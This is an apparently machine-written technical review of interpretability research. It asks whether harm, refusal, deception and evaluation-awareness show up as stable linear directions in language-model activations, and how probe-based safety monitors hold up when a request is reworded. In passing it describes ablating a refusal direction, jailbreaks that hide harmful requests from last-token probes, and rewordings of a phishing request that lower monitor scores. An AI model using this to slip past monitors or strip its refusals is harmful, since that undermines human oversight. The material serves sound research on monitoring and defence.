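# Whether kinds of harmful behaviour form stable, separable directions in language models when the wording changes

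## What it means for a kind of harmful behaviour to be a direction

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, turn text into long lists of numbers and compute their replies from those lists. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models, search the numbers for signs of what a text is about or what the model is about to do. Many of them describe what they find as *directions*, and they report one for harmful requests, another for refusing, and others for truth and deception. With a reliable direction for harm, a developer could screen every request with one small calculation, or change a model's behaviour without retraining it. But people can ask for the same thing in many ways, and a direction found with one phrasing may reflect the phrasing as much as the harm.

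### Text as points in a space

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each one. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer reads a token's list, computes something and adds the result back in, so at any depth the list is the sum of the starting list and everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Parts of each layer also copy information from one token's list to another's, so the last token's list can carry information about the whole request.

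An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. The list may contain hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, 4,000 numbers specify a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and the same arithmetic works in both.

A direction in the residual stream mixes many of its numbers in fixed proportions. Researchers look for directions, rather than for one number that tracks harm, because no single number has special standing. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that the model would behave exactly as before if the whole residual stream were rotated along with the weights that read from it and write to it.

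### A toy example with two numbers

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Three harmful requests give the points (5, 3), (4, 5) and (6, 4), and three harmless ones give (2, 1), (1, 0) and (3, −1). The harmful points average (5, 4) and the harmless points average (2, 0). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the difference in means, (3, 4), which is an arrow from the middle of the harmless group to the middle of the harmful one. The arrow has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1 in the same direction.

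Projecting an activation onto this direction means multiplying their matching numbers and adding the products. The harmful request at (5, 3) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4. The other harmful requests score 6.4 and 6.8, and the harmless ones score 2.0, 0.6 and 1.0. A cut-off of 3.7, halfway between the harmful and harmless averages, sorts all six correctly.

A linear probe is a classifier that computes σ(w · x + b), where x is the activation, w is a list of weights, b is an offset that sets the cut-off, and σ is a function that maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b on labelled examples and leaves the model unchanged. The difference in means is one choice of w, and other ways of choosing w can give quite different directions from the same model.

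Steering and ablation change the model's activations instead of reading them. Steering adds a direction to an activation. Adding (3, 4) to the harmless point (2, 1) gives (5, 5), which scores 7.0, well within the harmful range. Ablation removes a direction using the formula x − (x · r)r, where x is the activation and r is the direction scaled to length 1. It turns (5, 3) into (1.76, −1.32), which scores 0, as does every other point after ablation. The researcher then lets the model continue and examines what it writes.

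Cosine similarity compares two directions, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In two dimensions, for example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0. A low value is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular.

The cosine also depends on the coordinates. Doubling the first coordinate turns the perpendicular pair (3, 4) and (4, −3) into (6, 4) and (8, −3), which have a cosine of about 0.58. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that stretching a model's last layer this way leaves every prediction the same if the output weights undo the stretch. Training therefore does not determine which cosine is right at that layer. Yao, Li and Liu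 (2026) add in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the stretch doubles the first number of a steering vector but halves the first number of a probe. Comparing the two therefore requires a further assumption about the geometry, even though they look alike in code.

### Scoring a detector

AUROC is the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. In the toy example, the harmful request scores higher in all nine possible pairings, so the AUROC is 1.0.

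A monitor that reads every request to a busy service needs a stricter measure than AUROC. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, a million harmless requests a day produce 10,000 false alarms. TPR at 1% FPR is the share of harmful requests a detector catches when its cut-off is set to give that false-alarm rate. It depends almost entirely on the few harmless requests with the highest scores, which have little effect on AUROC. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.982 and a TPR of 0.797 for harm directions fitted in 12 small models. A nine-billion-parameter safety classifier already in use had an AUROC of 0.94 but a TPR of only 0.30, which means it missed 70% of harmful requests.

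### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts are directions goes back to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older language programs assigned to single words. In 2013, researchers found that the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman" (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*). The name "linear representation hypothesis" caught on in machine learning after *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) put the hypothesis in its current form, that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. An activation is then a sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, in which each W is the direction of one feature and each x is the strength of that feature in the text. The paper also showed, in very small networks, that a model can store more features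 than it has dimensions by making their directions almost perpendicular. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, the score along one can rise a little when another feature is present, which is called interference.

People use the hypothesis to make claims of different strengths. The claim that *all* features are single directions is false. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. A circle takes two dimensions, so no single direction captures the feature. Hardly any result could refute the weaker claim that *some* features are directions, so Lee and colleagues want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for every claim. The feature is linearly represented in that layer if some linear readout predicts it on that dataset with an average error below a stated tolerance.

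A linear probe's accuracy can depend on how the feature is defined. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

Park and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "linear". A concept may be a direction that many matched pairs of words share, something a linear probe can measure, or something a steering vector can change without affecting other concepts. They define a concept as anything that can vary in isolation, such as the language of a text, which can change from French to English while the meaning stays the same.

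Safety researchers soon applied the idea. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction that separates true from false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. *Representation Engineering* (2023) extracted a direction for honesty. On new examples, it could be used to tell with over 90% accuracy whether a model had been instructed to be honest or dishonest. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, extracted a single direction for refusal in each of 13 chat models, though *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) has since reported distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal.

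### Three things that "category" can mean

The phrase "category of harmful behaviour" can describe the topic of a request, the model's response to it, or the model's own conduct, and these can vary separately. If a user asks for malware, the topic is malware whether the model refuses or complies. If it complies, it may provide working code, or it may deliberately break the code and assure the user that it runs. Only the last case is deception or sabotage by the model. A model can also deceive a user who asks a harmless question, such as what the capital of France is.

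A topic label describes the request, not the model's answer. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained one probe for each of 55 topics from an existing dataset. The topics included weapons, racial hate, employment scams and tax planning, which is less obviously harmful. Each probe learned to distinguish ten requests on its topic from ten ordinary ones.

Response labels describe the reply, and one label is not enough. Arditi and colleagues scored every reply twice, once for stock phrases of refusal such as "I'm sorry" and once, with a separate classifier, for harmful content. An incoherent reply, for example, can avoid the stock phrases and still contain nothing harmful. Different senses of category are also easy to confuse. Arditi and colleagues computed their candidate refusal directions from harmful and harmless requests, then chose among them by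 their effect on replies.

Conduct is the hardest to label because the words alone may not show what the model is doing. *Representation Engineering* distinguishes a truthful model, which avoids asserting falsehoods, from an honest one, which asserts what it believes. A model that asserts a false belief is honest but untruthful, so two models could write the same false sentence with only one of them lying. One way around this problem is to have the model produce the deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes on model-generated arguments, some of which deceptively defended plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Their best probes distinguished the deceptive arguments from the rest with over 90% accuracy.

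### Four claims in one sentence

"The model has a direction for fraud" can mean that fraud can be read from the activations, that it can be separated from other categories, that its direction stays stable when the wording changes, or that the model uses that direction. The table shows a harmless request and a fraudulent one, each phrased three ways. The scores are invented and represent projections onto a direction fitted only to plain orders. The cut-off is 3.7, as in the toy example.

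| Phrasing | Harmless request | Score | Fraudulent request | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order | Write an email reminding customers to pay an invoice. | 1.0 | Write an email that tricks customers into revealing their bank passwords. | 6.0 |
| Question | What should I write to customers who have not paid an invoice? | 1.4 | What should I write to customers to trick them out of their bank passwords? | 5.0 |
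| Story | In my novel a bookkeeper emails customers about an unpaid invoice. Write the email in full. | 5.3 | In my novel a con artist emails customers to get their bank passwords. Write the email in full. | 6.4 |

A kind of harmful behaviour is **readable** if a probe can tell the two requests apart from the activations, at least in the phrasing it was trained on. The first row is enough to show this, but it does not establish that the probe has found fraud, because a probe can use any difference that helps separate the requests. Park and colleagues give the example of a collection in which French texts are mostly about men, where a probe for French could also learn to detect texts about men. Harm datasets have cruder versions of this problem. Llorente-Saguer noticed that the requests in one widely used harmful set all end in a full stop, while those in a common harmless set mostly do not.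 Punctuation alone would separate the two sets almost perfectly, so he removed it before fitting anything.

The direction for one kind of harm is **separable** if it distinguishes that harm from others. Fraud is separable, for example, if the password emails score high on its direction and requests for malware do not. Suppose the direction for fraud is (4, 3) and the one for malware is (3, 4). Both pick out harmful requests in the toy space without error, but their cosine is 0.96, so they point in almost the same direction and the fraud probe would also flag a request for malware. Probes for 55 topics could therefore all be accurate even if each one only detected harm in general.

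**Stable.** A frozen probe, which keeps the direction and cut-off from the first row unchanged, still works on the questions. On the stories it wrongly flags the bookkeeper's email, which scores 5.3, higher than even the fraudulent question. Across all six requests the AUROC falls to 8 out of 9, or 0.89. The original cut-off fails on the stories, but the con artist still scores higher than the bookkeeper, so a probe refitted on stories could separate them. A report that the direction "generalises" might refer to the result for either the frozen or the refitted probe.

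Work on ordinary words gives some general reason to expect a concept's representation to shift when the wording changes. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence and then into sentences that stressed aspects such as the word's category or the feelings it evokes. The words' activations shifted in different directions and by different amounts, and in the models they tested no single direction accounted for more than about 15% of the variation in those shifts. The words were not requests and had nothing to do with harm, so the result is more relevant to the idea that a concept has one fixed direction than to any particular harm direction.

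**The model uses the direction.** A probe can find information that plays no part in producing the reply, so testing this claim requires an intervention. *Representation Engineering* lists three kinds: strengthen or suppress the direction and see whether behaviour changes, remove it and see what the model can no longer do, or remove it and then restore it to see whether the ability returns. For the password email, the researcher would ablate the direction and read the new reply. If the model uses the direction to decide whether to refuse, ablation should make refusals rarer. If the model uses it to write fraud, the email should become less fraudulent. If ablation changes the reply to the order but not the reply to the story, the experiment has shown that the model uses the direction for orders, but not that it does so for stories.

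## How a direction is extracted and how much the method decides

The toy example started with six points already given. To extract a direction from a real model, a researcher has to choose the texts, how to present them to the model, which layer and token to read, and a formula that turns the activations into a direction. Two researchers looking for a harm direction can choose differently at each step and end up with directions that have little in common.

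### Choosing the texts

Llorente-Saguer worked with 12 small models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families. From each family he used a base model with no training as an assistant, a version trained to follow instructions, and a copy of that version with its refusals removed. For every model he fitted directions to 100 direct harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset and 100 everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset.

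Every AdvBench request ended in a full stop, and a classifier that checked only the final punctuation distinguished AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC above 0.99. Stripping the full stops removes that accidental difference, but there may be others that nobody has noticed. Testing the directions on collections not used to fit them is a better safeguard, and they kept most of their accuracy on three such collections.

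The phrasing of the texts also shapes the direction. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions for evaluation awareness, a model's internal sign that it is facing a test. Noël wrapped identical tasks in six phrasings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use. Pairing them gave 36 directions for each of ten models. Two directions from the same pair of phrasings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37. A single task recovered a phrasing's direction almost exactly, so collecting more tasks gives a very precise direction for one phrasing. Noël did not repeat this comparison for harm, but researchers build harm and refusal directions with the same subtraction.

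Mixing several phrasings in the fitting set may not solve the problem. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (*Do You CARE to Generalize?*, 2026) point out that harmful and harmless requests may separate along one direction when they are plain and along another when they involve role play. A single direction fitted to both kinds can then match neither, and part of it may capture the difference in style.

### Choosing where to read

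Input to a chat model normally follows a template, a fixed set of markers before and after the user's message. Llorente-Saguer extracted activations with and without the template, and in each case tried two ways of reducing a whole request to one list of numbers. Last-token reading takes the activation at the final token. Max-pooling takes the highest number across all tokens at each position in the list. If three tokens have the activations (1, 4), (3, 2) and (2, 0), last-token reading gives (2, 0) and max-pooling gives (3, 4), although no token had the activation (3, 4). Max-pooling also depends on the coordinates, since rotating the residual stream could change which tokens supply the highest numbers.

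He fitted a direction at every layer and kept the one with the highest AUROC on 100 further requests. In three model families, almost any layer would have worked. In Qwen2.5, though, the directions had AUROCs below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20, and a researcher who looked only at those layers might have concluded that these models hardly represent harm. At layer 22, the instruction-tuned model reached 0.975.

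Arditi and colleagues chose their refusal direction by its effect on replies. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, applied the same kind of test to twelve models with the same training data and safety training but different random seeds. They computed a candidate direction for each combination of 16 layers and seven token positions. To pass, a candidate had to induce refusals when added, have little effect on the model's other output when removed, and come from outside the last few layers. No combination passed in all twelve models, and the most successful combination passed in five.

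Published descriptions of methods don't specify smaller choices, such as whether blank tokens count towards an average. Noël scored 12 versions of one published method, all consistent with its description. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variation in the final score, more than any other source and roughly ten times as much as the choice of model.

### Turning activations into a direction

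Let μ₁ be the average harmful activation and μ₀ the average harmless one. The difference in means, scaled to length 1, involves no training:

w = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

Logistic regression trains the linear probe described earlier. It gives each request a probability of being harmful, p = σ(w · x + b), and searches for the w and b that minimise

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

where y is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. A request well on the wrong side of the cut-off adds a lot to this sum, and one far out on the correct side adds almost nothing.

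Llorente-Saguer did not use logistic regression. He used the difference in means and a formula called Soft-AUC, which compares every harmful request xᵢ with every harmless request xⱼ and searches for the w of length 1 that maximises

U(w) = (1 / n₁n₀) Σᵢ Σⱼ σ( w · (xᵢ − xⱼ) )

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless requests. If σ jumped straight from 0 to 1, U would be the AUROC itself, but the search needs a slope to follow and a jump has none. In the toy example, the closest harmful and harmless scores are 5.4 and 2.0, and that pair contributes 0.97. The most distant pair, 6.8 and 0.6, contributes 0.998. Nearly all the room for improvement is in pairs that are close together.

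All three formulas give the same direction when each class forms a round, normally distributed cloud of the same size. They can diverge when the clouds are stretched. Suppose the averages differ by (3, 4), as in the toy example, but within each class the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 16. The difference in means is still (3, 4). *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient* (2014) gives the logistic regression weights as Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) for large, normally distributed classes with averages μ₀ and μ₁ and the same covariance matrix Σ. This matrix records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. In this example the formula divides the gap in each number by that number's variance, which gives (3, 0.25). This direction is 48 degrees from the difference in means and has an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.86 for (3, 4).

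The direction that best separates two classes can differ from the direction along which the model represents the feature. Marks and Tegmark consider a model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not quite perpendicular to it. Logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the truth direction, because the tilt cancels interference from the unrelated feature. The difference in means between true and false statements still follows the truth direction if the unrelated feature is equally common in both groups. In their experiments, the difference in means classified about as well as logistic regression, and intervening along it had more effect on the model's output.

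A difference in means includes everything that differs between the two sets of texts, even if it is unrelated to the behaviour being studied. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares refusals with wrong answers and reports a cosine of only 0.46 between the difference in means and a trained probe at the same layer. The difference in means included differences in the questions' topics and in how recent their subjects were. The probe's direction mostly reflected the tone and opening words of a refusal.

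Small samples complicate the choice further. Activations in Llorente-Saguer's smallest models have 896 dimensions, enough for a flat boundary to almost always split 200 points perfectly, even with random labels. Logistic regression then has no best w, because lengthening a w that separates the points always lowers the sum. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) describes how training then moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, which favours features that vary a lot. The covariance formula shrinks the weight of those features, so it poorly predicts what logistic regression does with a few hundred examples.

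In Llorente-Saguer's 12 models, the difference-in-means and Soft-AUC directions were 9 degrees apart on average, and never more than 25. They were close partly because the Soft-AUC search starts at the difference in means and stops after at most 300 steps. Despite the small angle, using the Soft-AUC direction instead of the difference in means raised the average true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate from 0.706 to 0.797, although the AUROC rose only from 0.975 to 0.982.

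He tried four other strategies. One also learned from harmful examples but scored each request by its angle to the direction, reaching an AUROC of 0.962. The other three used no harmful examples. They relied on a random direction, the direction along which harmless requests vary most, and the angle from the average harmless request. None of the three caught more than 8% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate. The random direction still had an AUROC of 0.74 in one model after he picked the better of its two signs, so 0.5 is too low a baseline for this kind of test.

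### Two pooling choices, 73 degrees apart

On the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer wrapped the same requests in the chat template and extracted two harm directions from the same layer, one by max-pooling and one from the last token. The two directions were 73 degrees apart on average at the layer that suited max-pooling, and 75 degrees at the layer that suited the last token. Two unrelated directions would be almost 90 degrees apart, so these overlap only slightly.

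The comparison changes both the formula and the pooling, because the max-pooled direction came from Soft-AUC and the last-token direction was a difference in means. The formula explains little of the gap. He also reports that the max-pooled difference in means keeps between 89% and 98% of its length after the last-token direction is removed from it, so two directions fitted with the same formula are still 63 to 79 degrees apart.

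Each direction still classified well on the other's activations. The max-pooled direction averaged an AUROC of 0.983 on last-token activations, and the last-token direction averaged 0.940 on max-pooled activations. Both averaged about 0.99 on their own activations.

These results are compatible because a direction classifies well whenever the gap between the classes along it is large compared with the spread along it, and many directions can meet that condition. In the toy example, the first number alone sorts the six requests correctly (4, 5 and 6 against 1, 2 and 3), and so does the second (3, 4 and 5 against −1, 0 and 1). The two directions are perpendicular, and each has an AUROC of 1.0. In the real models, the last-token direction captures 20% to 46% of the length of the max-pooled gap, which is enough to classify well if requests vary little along that direction.

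### Removing a direction and fitting again

Llorente-Saguer then tested how much information about harm remains after a given direction is removed from every activation. To do this, he fitted a new direction with Soft-AUC after the removal and tested it. The table gives the range of results over the four instruction-tuned models.

| Activations | Direction removed | AUROC before | AUROC after refitting |
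| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max-pooled, no template | Their own difference in means | 0.98–0.99 | 0.52–0.68 |
| Last token, template | Their own difference in means | 0.99–1.00 | 0.60–0.81 |
| Max-pooled, template | Last-token direction | 0.93–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Max-pooled, no template | Last-token direction | 0.97–0.99 | 0.97–0.98 |

The paper gives two sets of results for last-token activations without their own direction. The sets disagree on two models (0.81 and 0.60 for Llama-3.2, 0.79 and 0.73 for Gemma-3), and the table covers both sets.

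The large drops are weak evidence for Llorente-Saguer's conclusion that each extraction concentrates harm along one direction, because most of the drop follows from arithmetic. Removing the difference in means always makes the two class averages in the fitting set identical. No linear score can then be higher on average for the harmful requests in that set, and logistic regression would return weights of zero. In the toy example, only one direction remains after the removal, and its AUROC is 5 out of 9. Two classes that differed in many independent ways would show much the same drop.

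Removing the last-token direction changed the AUROC on max-pooled activations by at most 0.02. This result was not mathematically guaranteed, because the removed direction came from the other pooling method. If max-pooling and last-token reading had found the same direction, removing it would have ruined the AUROC for both. The small change is therefore good evidence that the two methods find different directions.

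### Why the token matters

A token's activation starts from a list of numbers specific to that token, so a score read there can reflect which token it is. Chang and colleagues found this problem in a harm direction they had built as a control. They used 75 separately trained one-billion-parameter models, covering 25 mixtures of training data with three random seeds each. In each model, they computed the direction as the difference between the mean activations for 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions at the last instruction token, then used it to score a large set of test prompts.

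The identity of the last token explained 97–99% of the variation in the harm scores in 71 of the 75 runs, but only 3–5% in the other four. A token that ends only one prompt automatically explains that prompt's score, which inflates these percentages. This cannot be the main reason for the high percentages, because the four low runs used the same prompts.

The likely cause is again how the texts end. 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word rather than punctuation, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. Llorente-Saguer found the reverse, with punctuation after the harmful requests, although both studies drew on AdvBench and Alpaca. The studies used differently prepared copies of these datasets, and the preparation alone could have reversed what a probe learns when it is trained without controlling for how texts end.

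The effect of the last token can make a harm direction look more stable across separately trained models than it is. In 21 of the 25 data mixtures, the models' harm scores correlated at about 0.99, but the correlation fell to 0.74 when Chang and colleagues subtracted the average score for each last token. The models still agreed on something beyond the token, but much less closely. It is not known what the direction measures in the other four runs, and Chang and colleagues stopped using it as a point of comparison.

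Reading at the end of the chat template avoids part of the problem, because every prompt ends in the same token and any difference must come from earlier text. In Llorente-Saguer's four instruction-tuned models, moving from the last token of the bare request to the last token of the template raised the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate from 0.693 to 0.908. But when Chang and colleagues read their refusal direction at the end of the template, the instruction's last token still explained 19–57% of the variation in scores.

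Reading from the text sometimes works better than reading from the template. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which studies short-term and long-term thinking, moving the reading from a line break in the template to the last token of the actual text made the difference-in-means vector more than ten times longer and raised probe accuracy from about 93% to 99.2%. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), last-token probes worked in the middle and later layers of five models, but in a sixth they were close to chance in all but the first few layers.

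Evidence of harm that is detectable at earlier tokens may be lost by the last token. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained last-token probes on plain requests and tested them on jailbreaks, which here wrap a harmful request in role play or other misleading instructions. Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the jailbreaks that the probes missed, and in all 279 the same probe gave a high score at the request's tokens. Taking the highest score over all tokens does not solve this, because it also flagged every harmless prompt in XSTest, a collection of safe requests that resemble harmful ones. Llorente-Saguer's max-pooling avoids this failure because he pools the activations before fitting the direction.

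### What "the harm direction" refers to

Further training can move the direction even when the extraction procedure stays the same. In three of the model families Llorente-Saguer tested, the difference-in-means direction rotated by 17 to 39 degrees between the base and instruction-tuned models, and the base model's direction still gave nearly the same AUROC on both. In Gemma-3, it rotated by 73 degrees. At a 1% false positive rate, the base model's direction caught 17.5% of harmful requests in the instruction-tuned model, compared with 75% for that model's own direction.

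"The harm direction" is therefore shorthand for the direction that one procedure finds in one model. Llorente-Saguer draws much the same conclusion, and he leaves open whether max-pooling and last-token reading give two views of one feature or find two separate features. The second is a serious possibility because other researchers have found harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. So if one paper's fraud direction is 70 degrees from another paper's malware direction, the two kinds of harm may be distinct, or the papers may have pooled differently. Telling which is true requires comparing directions extracted in the same way, from the same model and from texts with the same phrasing.

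## How robustness to rewording is measured

To test whether a direction survives rewording, a researcher changes the wording of the texts and keeps the model, layer, token position and formula fixed. Two researchers can do this with the same model and report opposite results if one tests the original direction on the reworded texts and the other fits a new direction to them. A third might compare the two directions, but sampling noise can make them differ even when the underlying direction is the same.

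### Changing the words but not the request

The table applies the usual kinds of rewording to the fraudulent request from the earlier example.

| Change | Example | How the meaning can slip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Write an email that tricks customers into revealing their bank passwords. | |
| Typos | Write an emsil that tricks customers into revealing their bank passwprds. | Heavy typos make words unreadable |
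| Punctuation | The same request without its full stop | Losing a question mark can turn a question into a statement |
| Paraphrase | Draft a message that fools customers into giving away their banking logins. | "Logins" also covers user names |
| Word order | An email that tricks customers into revealing their bank passwords, write. | Long sentences become ambiguous |
| Style | hey can u write smth that gets customers to cough up their bank passwords | The trickery is now only implied |
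| Translation | Écris un e-mail qui amène par la ruse les clients à révéler leurs mots de passe bancaires. | Translation errors |
| Framing | In my novel a con artist emails customers to get their bank passwords. Write the email in full. | The user may want fiction and not a tool |

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used software to make several of these changes to true and false statements. They added typos and stray punctuation in increasing amounts, rearranged clauses into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which makes true statements false and false statements true. They wanted more natural rewordings, but found it hard to automate paraphrases that keep the meaning and still differ enough from the original.

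To put such different changes on one scale, they measured the perplexity of each text:

exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens and P is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. Unusual text has high perplexity, so the slope of AUROC against perplexity measures how fast a probe gets worse as text becomes more unusual. Perplexity doesn't capture every change in wording. For example, translation hardly raised it despite replacing nearly every word.

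A test can also keep the text fixed and change only what surrounds it. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, extracted directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception, from synthetic stories. They gave one model the same stories in five formats, including bare text and a reply to a user who had asked for a story, and took the directions only from the story's tokens. Directions from different formats mostly had cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97.

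### Checking that the meaning survived

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) gave three chat models 100 prompts in a clean version, a version with a few typos, and a version with typos in every second word. A separate language model compared the replies to the clean and misspelled prompts. It judged that the chat model had understood the same request in 94.6% of 594 comparisons, but that the replies were substantively the same in only 76.6%.

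The gap between those figures matters because rewording a request can change its refusal label without changing its harm label. A harm probe should give the same answer as long as the request means the same thing. If typos made the model comply, however, a refusal probe should give a different answer, so the researcher has to label the new reply. The judge also declined to assess six comparisons, all from one prompt about biosecurity. If a judge refuses to assess the most dangerous texts, the test will exclude them.

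No judge can settle some cases of new framing, because the correct label depends on how the researcher defines harm. Answering the novelist's request would still produce a working phishing email. A researcher who labels texts by what someone could do with the answer will call the request harmful, but one who labels them by what the user says they want may not. If the two disagree, the same low score is an error in the first study and correct in the second.

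Researchers also need to reword the harmless texts. If only the harmful ones become stories, a probe that detects stories will appear to detect harm. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined this problem in probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. A standard probe labelled more than 94% of ordinary-use prompts as tests when they had the format of a benchmark question. Probes trained on paired data, in which format and context varied separately, learned to detect the context.

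### Frozen and refitted probes

Monitors in use are frozen probes, so the frozen test shows how well a monitor would work on new wording. Haller and colleagues argue that this test reveals little about how robustly the model represents the information. They therefore refitted all of their more than 2,000 probes, training each on some of the reworded texts and testing it on others.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that a frozen direction for honesty had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original kind of question, but only 0.52 to 0.59, close to chance, on paraphrased questions in five types of model. Swapping single words lowered the score about as much as translating the questions into another language and back. This suggests that the amount of rewording may not be what matters, and that the direction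 depended on something even the mildest paraphrase removes. Refitting the probe on paraphrased questions would show whether the information had moved to a different direction or disappeared.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works | Works | The old direction still separates the classes |
| Fails | Works | The classes are still separable, but the old direction or cut-off misses the difference |
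| Fails | Fails | The difference is no longer readable at that layer and token, or the rewording changed the meaning |
| Works | Fails | Something went wrong with the refit |

Success for both probes doesn't show that the direction stayed where it was, since many directions can separate the same two classes.

When only the refitted probe works, the model may still represent the property, but in a different place. For example, earlier non-linear truth probes failed on negated statements, but Haller and colleagues found that refitted ones did about as well as before. A refitted probe can also succeed by picking up a new cue. If one program rewrote the harmful texts and another rewrote the harmless ones, the probe may have learned to recognise which program rewrote each text.

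If both probes fail, the information might still be present at another layer or in a form a linear probe can't use. Haller and colleagues tried several layers and a small neural network alongside the linear probe, which makes those explanations less likely. The refit may also have had too few examples.

A frozen probe can outperform a refitted one if it was fitted on thousands of texts and the refitted probe on a few dozen, even though refitting could have produced the same direction. Scherbakov and colleagues avoided this by fitting both directions on the same number of stories. The median difference in AUROC was then at most 0.002 for languages, genres and story-writing models that the frozen direction had not been fitted to.

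### A shifted cut-off or a lost ranking

Suppose a rewording adds the same vector s to every activation. The scores of harmful and harmless texts all shift by w · s, so their order and the AUROC within that wording stay the same. Only the cut-off has to change. In the earlier table of invented scores, for example, a cut-off of 5.85 would separate the two stories.

A frozen direction ranks examples less well when rewording changes the direction of the gap between the classes. The frozen direction in the toy example was (0.6, 0.8). If harmful and harmless stories differed by (4, −3), the gap along that direction would be 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. Harmful stories would on average score no higher than harmless ones, and no cut-off would help. A probe refitted along (4, −3) could still tell them apart.

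Researchers can distinguish a shift in a probe's scores from a loss of ranking accuracy by reporting AUROC within each wording as well as accuracy at the old cut-off. AUROC over all wordings together also matters, because a monitor can't use a separate cut-off for stories unless it can identify them. Resetting the cut-off also doesn't fix ranking errors that occur only among the highest-scoring texts. David and colleagues found that ordinary typos lowered one harm probe's TPR at 1% FPR from 97.4% to 85.4%, even with the cut-off reset for misspelled texts, while its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

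### Comparing directions across wordings

Another approach is to extract a separate direction for each category in each wording and measure the cosine similarity between them. A stable category's direction should be more similar to its own direction in another wording than to other categories' directions in the same wording. Suppose the direction for fraud phrased as an order has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the direction for fraud phrased as a story, but 0.8 with the direction for malware phrased as an order. Changing the wording then moves the direction further than changing the category does, so the 0.6 does not show that the fraud direction is stable.

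In *SAFE-Dict*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on models that control robots from images and written instructions. For each concept, such as a knife, they generated sentences from several families of templates, including "pick up the knife and…" and "move the knife to…". For each family, they took the main direction of variation in the activations as the concept's direction. Directions for the same concept in different templates were substantially more alike than directions for different concepts in the same template. Safety filters built from two different template families also performed about the same, with 8.1% and 8.7% of attacks succeeding.

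This test is fairly easy to pass because every template names the object. The directions could be similar because the sentences share the word "knife", even if the model has no stable representation of the danger. A comparable test for fraud would need some wordings that never mention fraud, tricks or passwords.

### How far apart noise puts two estimates

Two samples of prompts never give exactly the same difference in means, even if the wording has not changed. If each class has n prompts and the noise is independent with variance σ² in each of D dimensions, each class mean has variance σ²/n per dimension. Subtracting one mean from the other adds their variances, giving 2σ²/n per dimension, so the noise in the estimated difference has an expected squared length of 2Dσ²/n.

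Two estimates from separate prompts share the true difference but not the noise. Their dot product averages L², and each has an average squared length of L² + 2Dσ²/n. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the expected cosine is therefore close to

r = L² / (L² + 2Dσ²/n)

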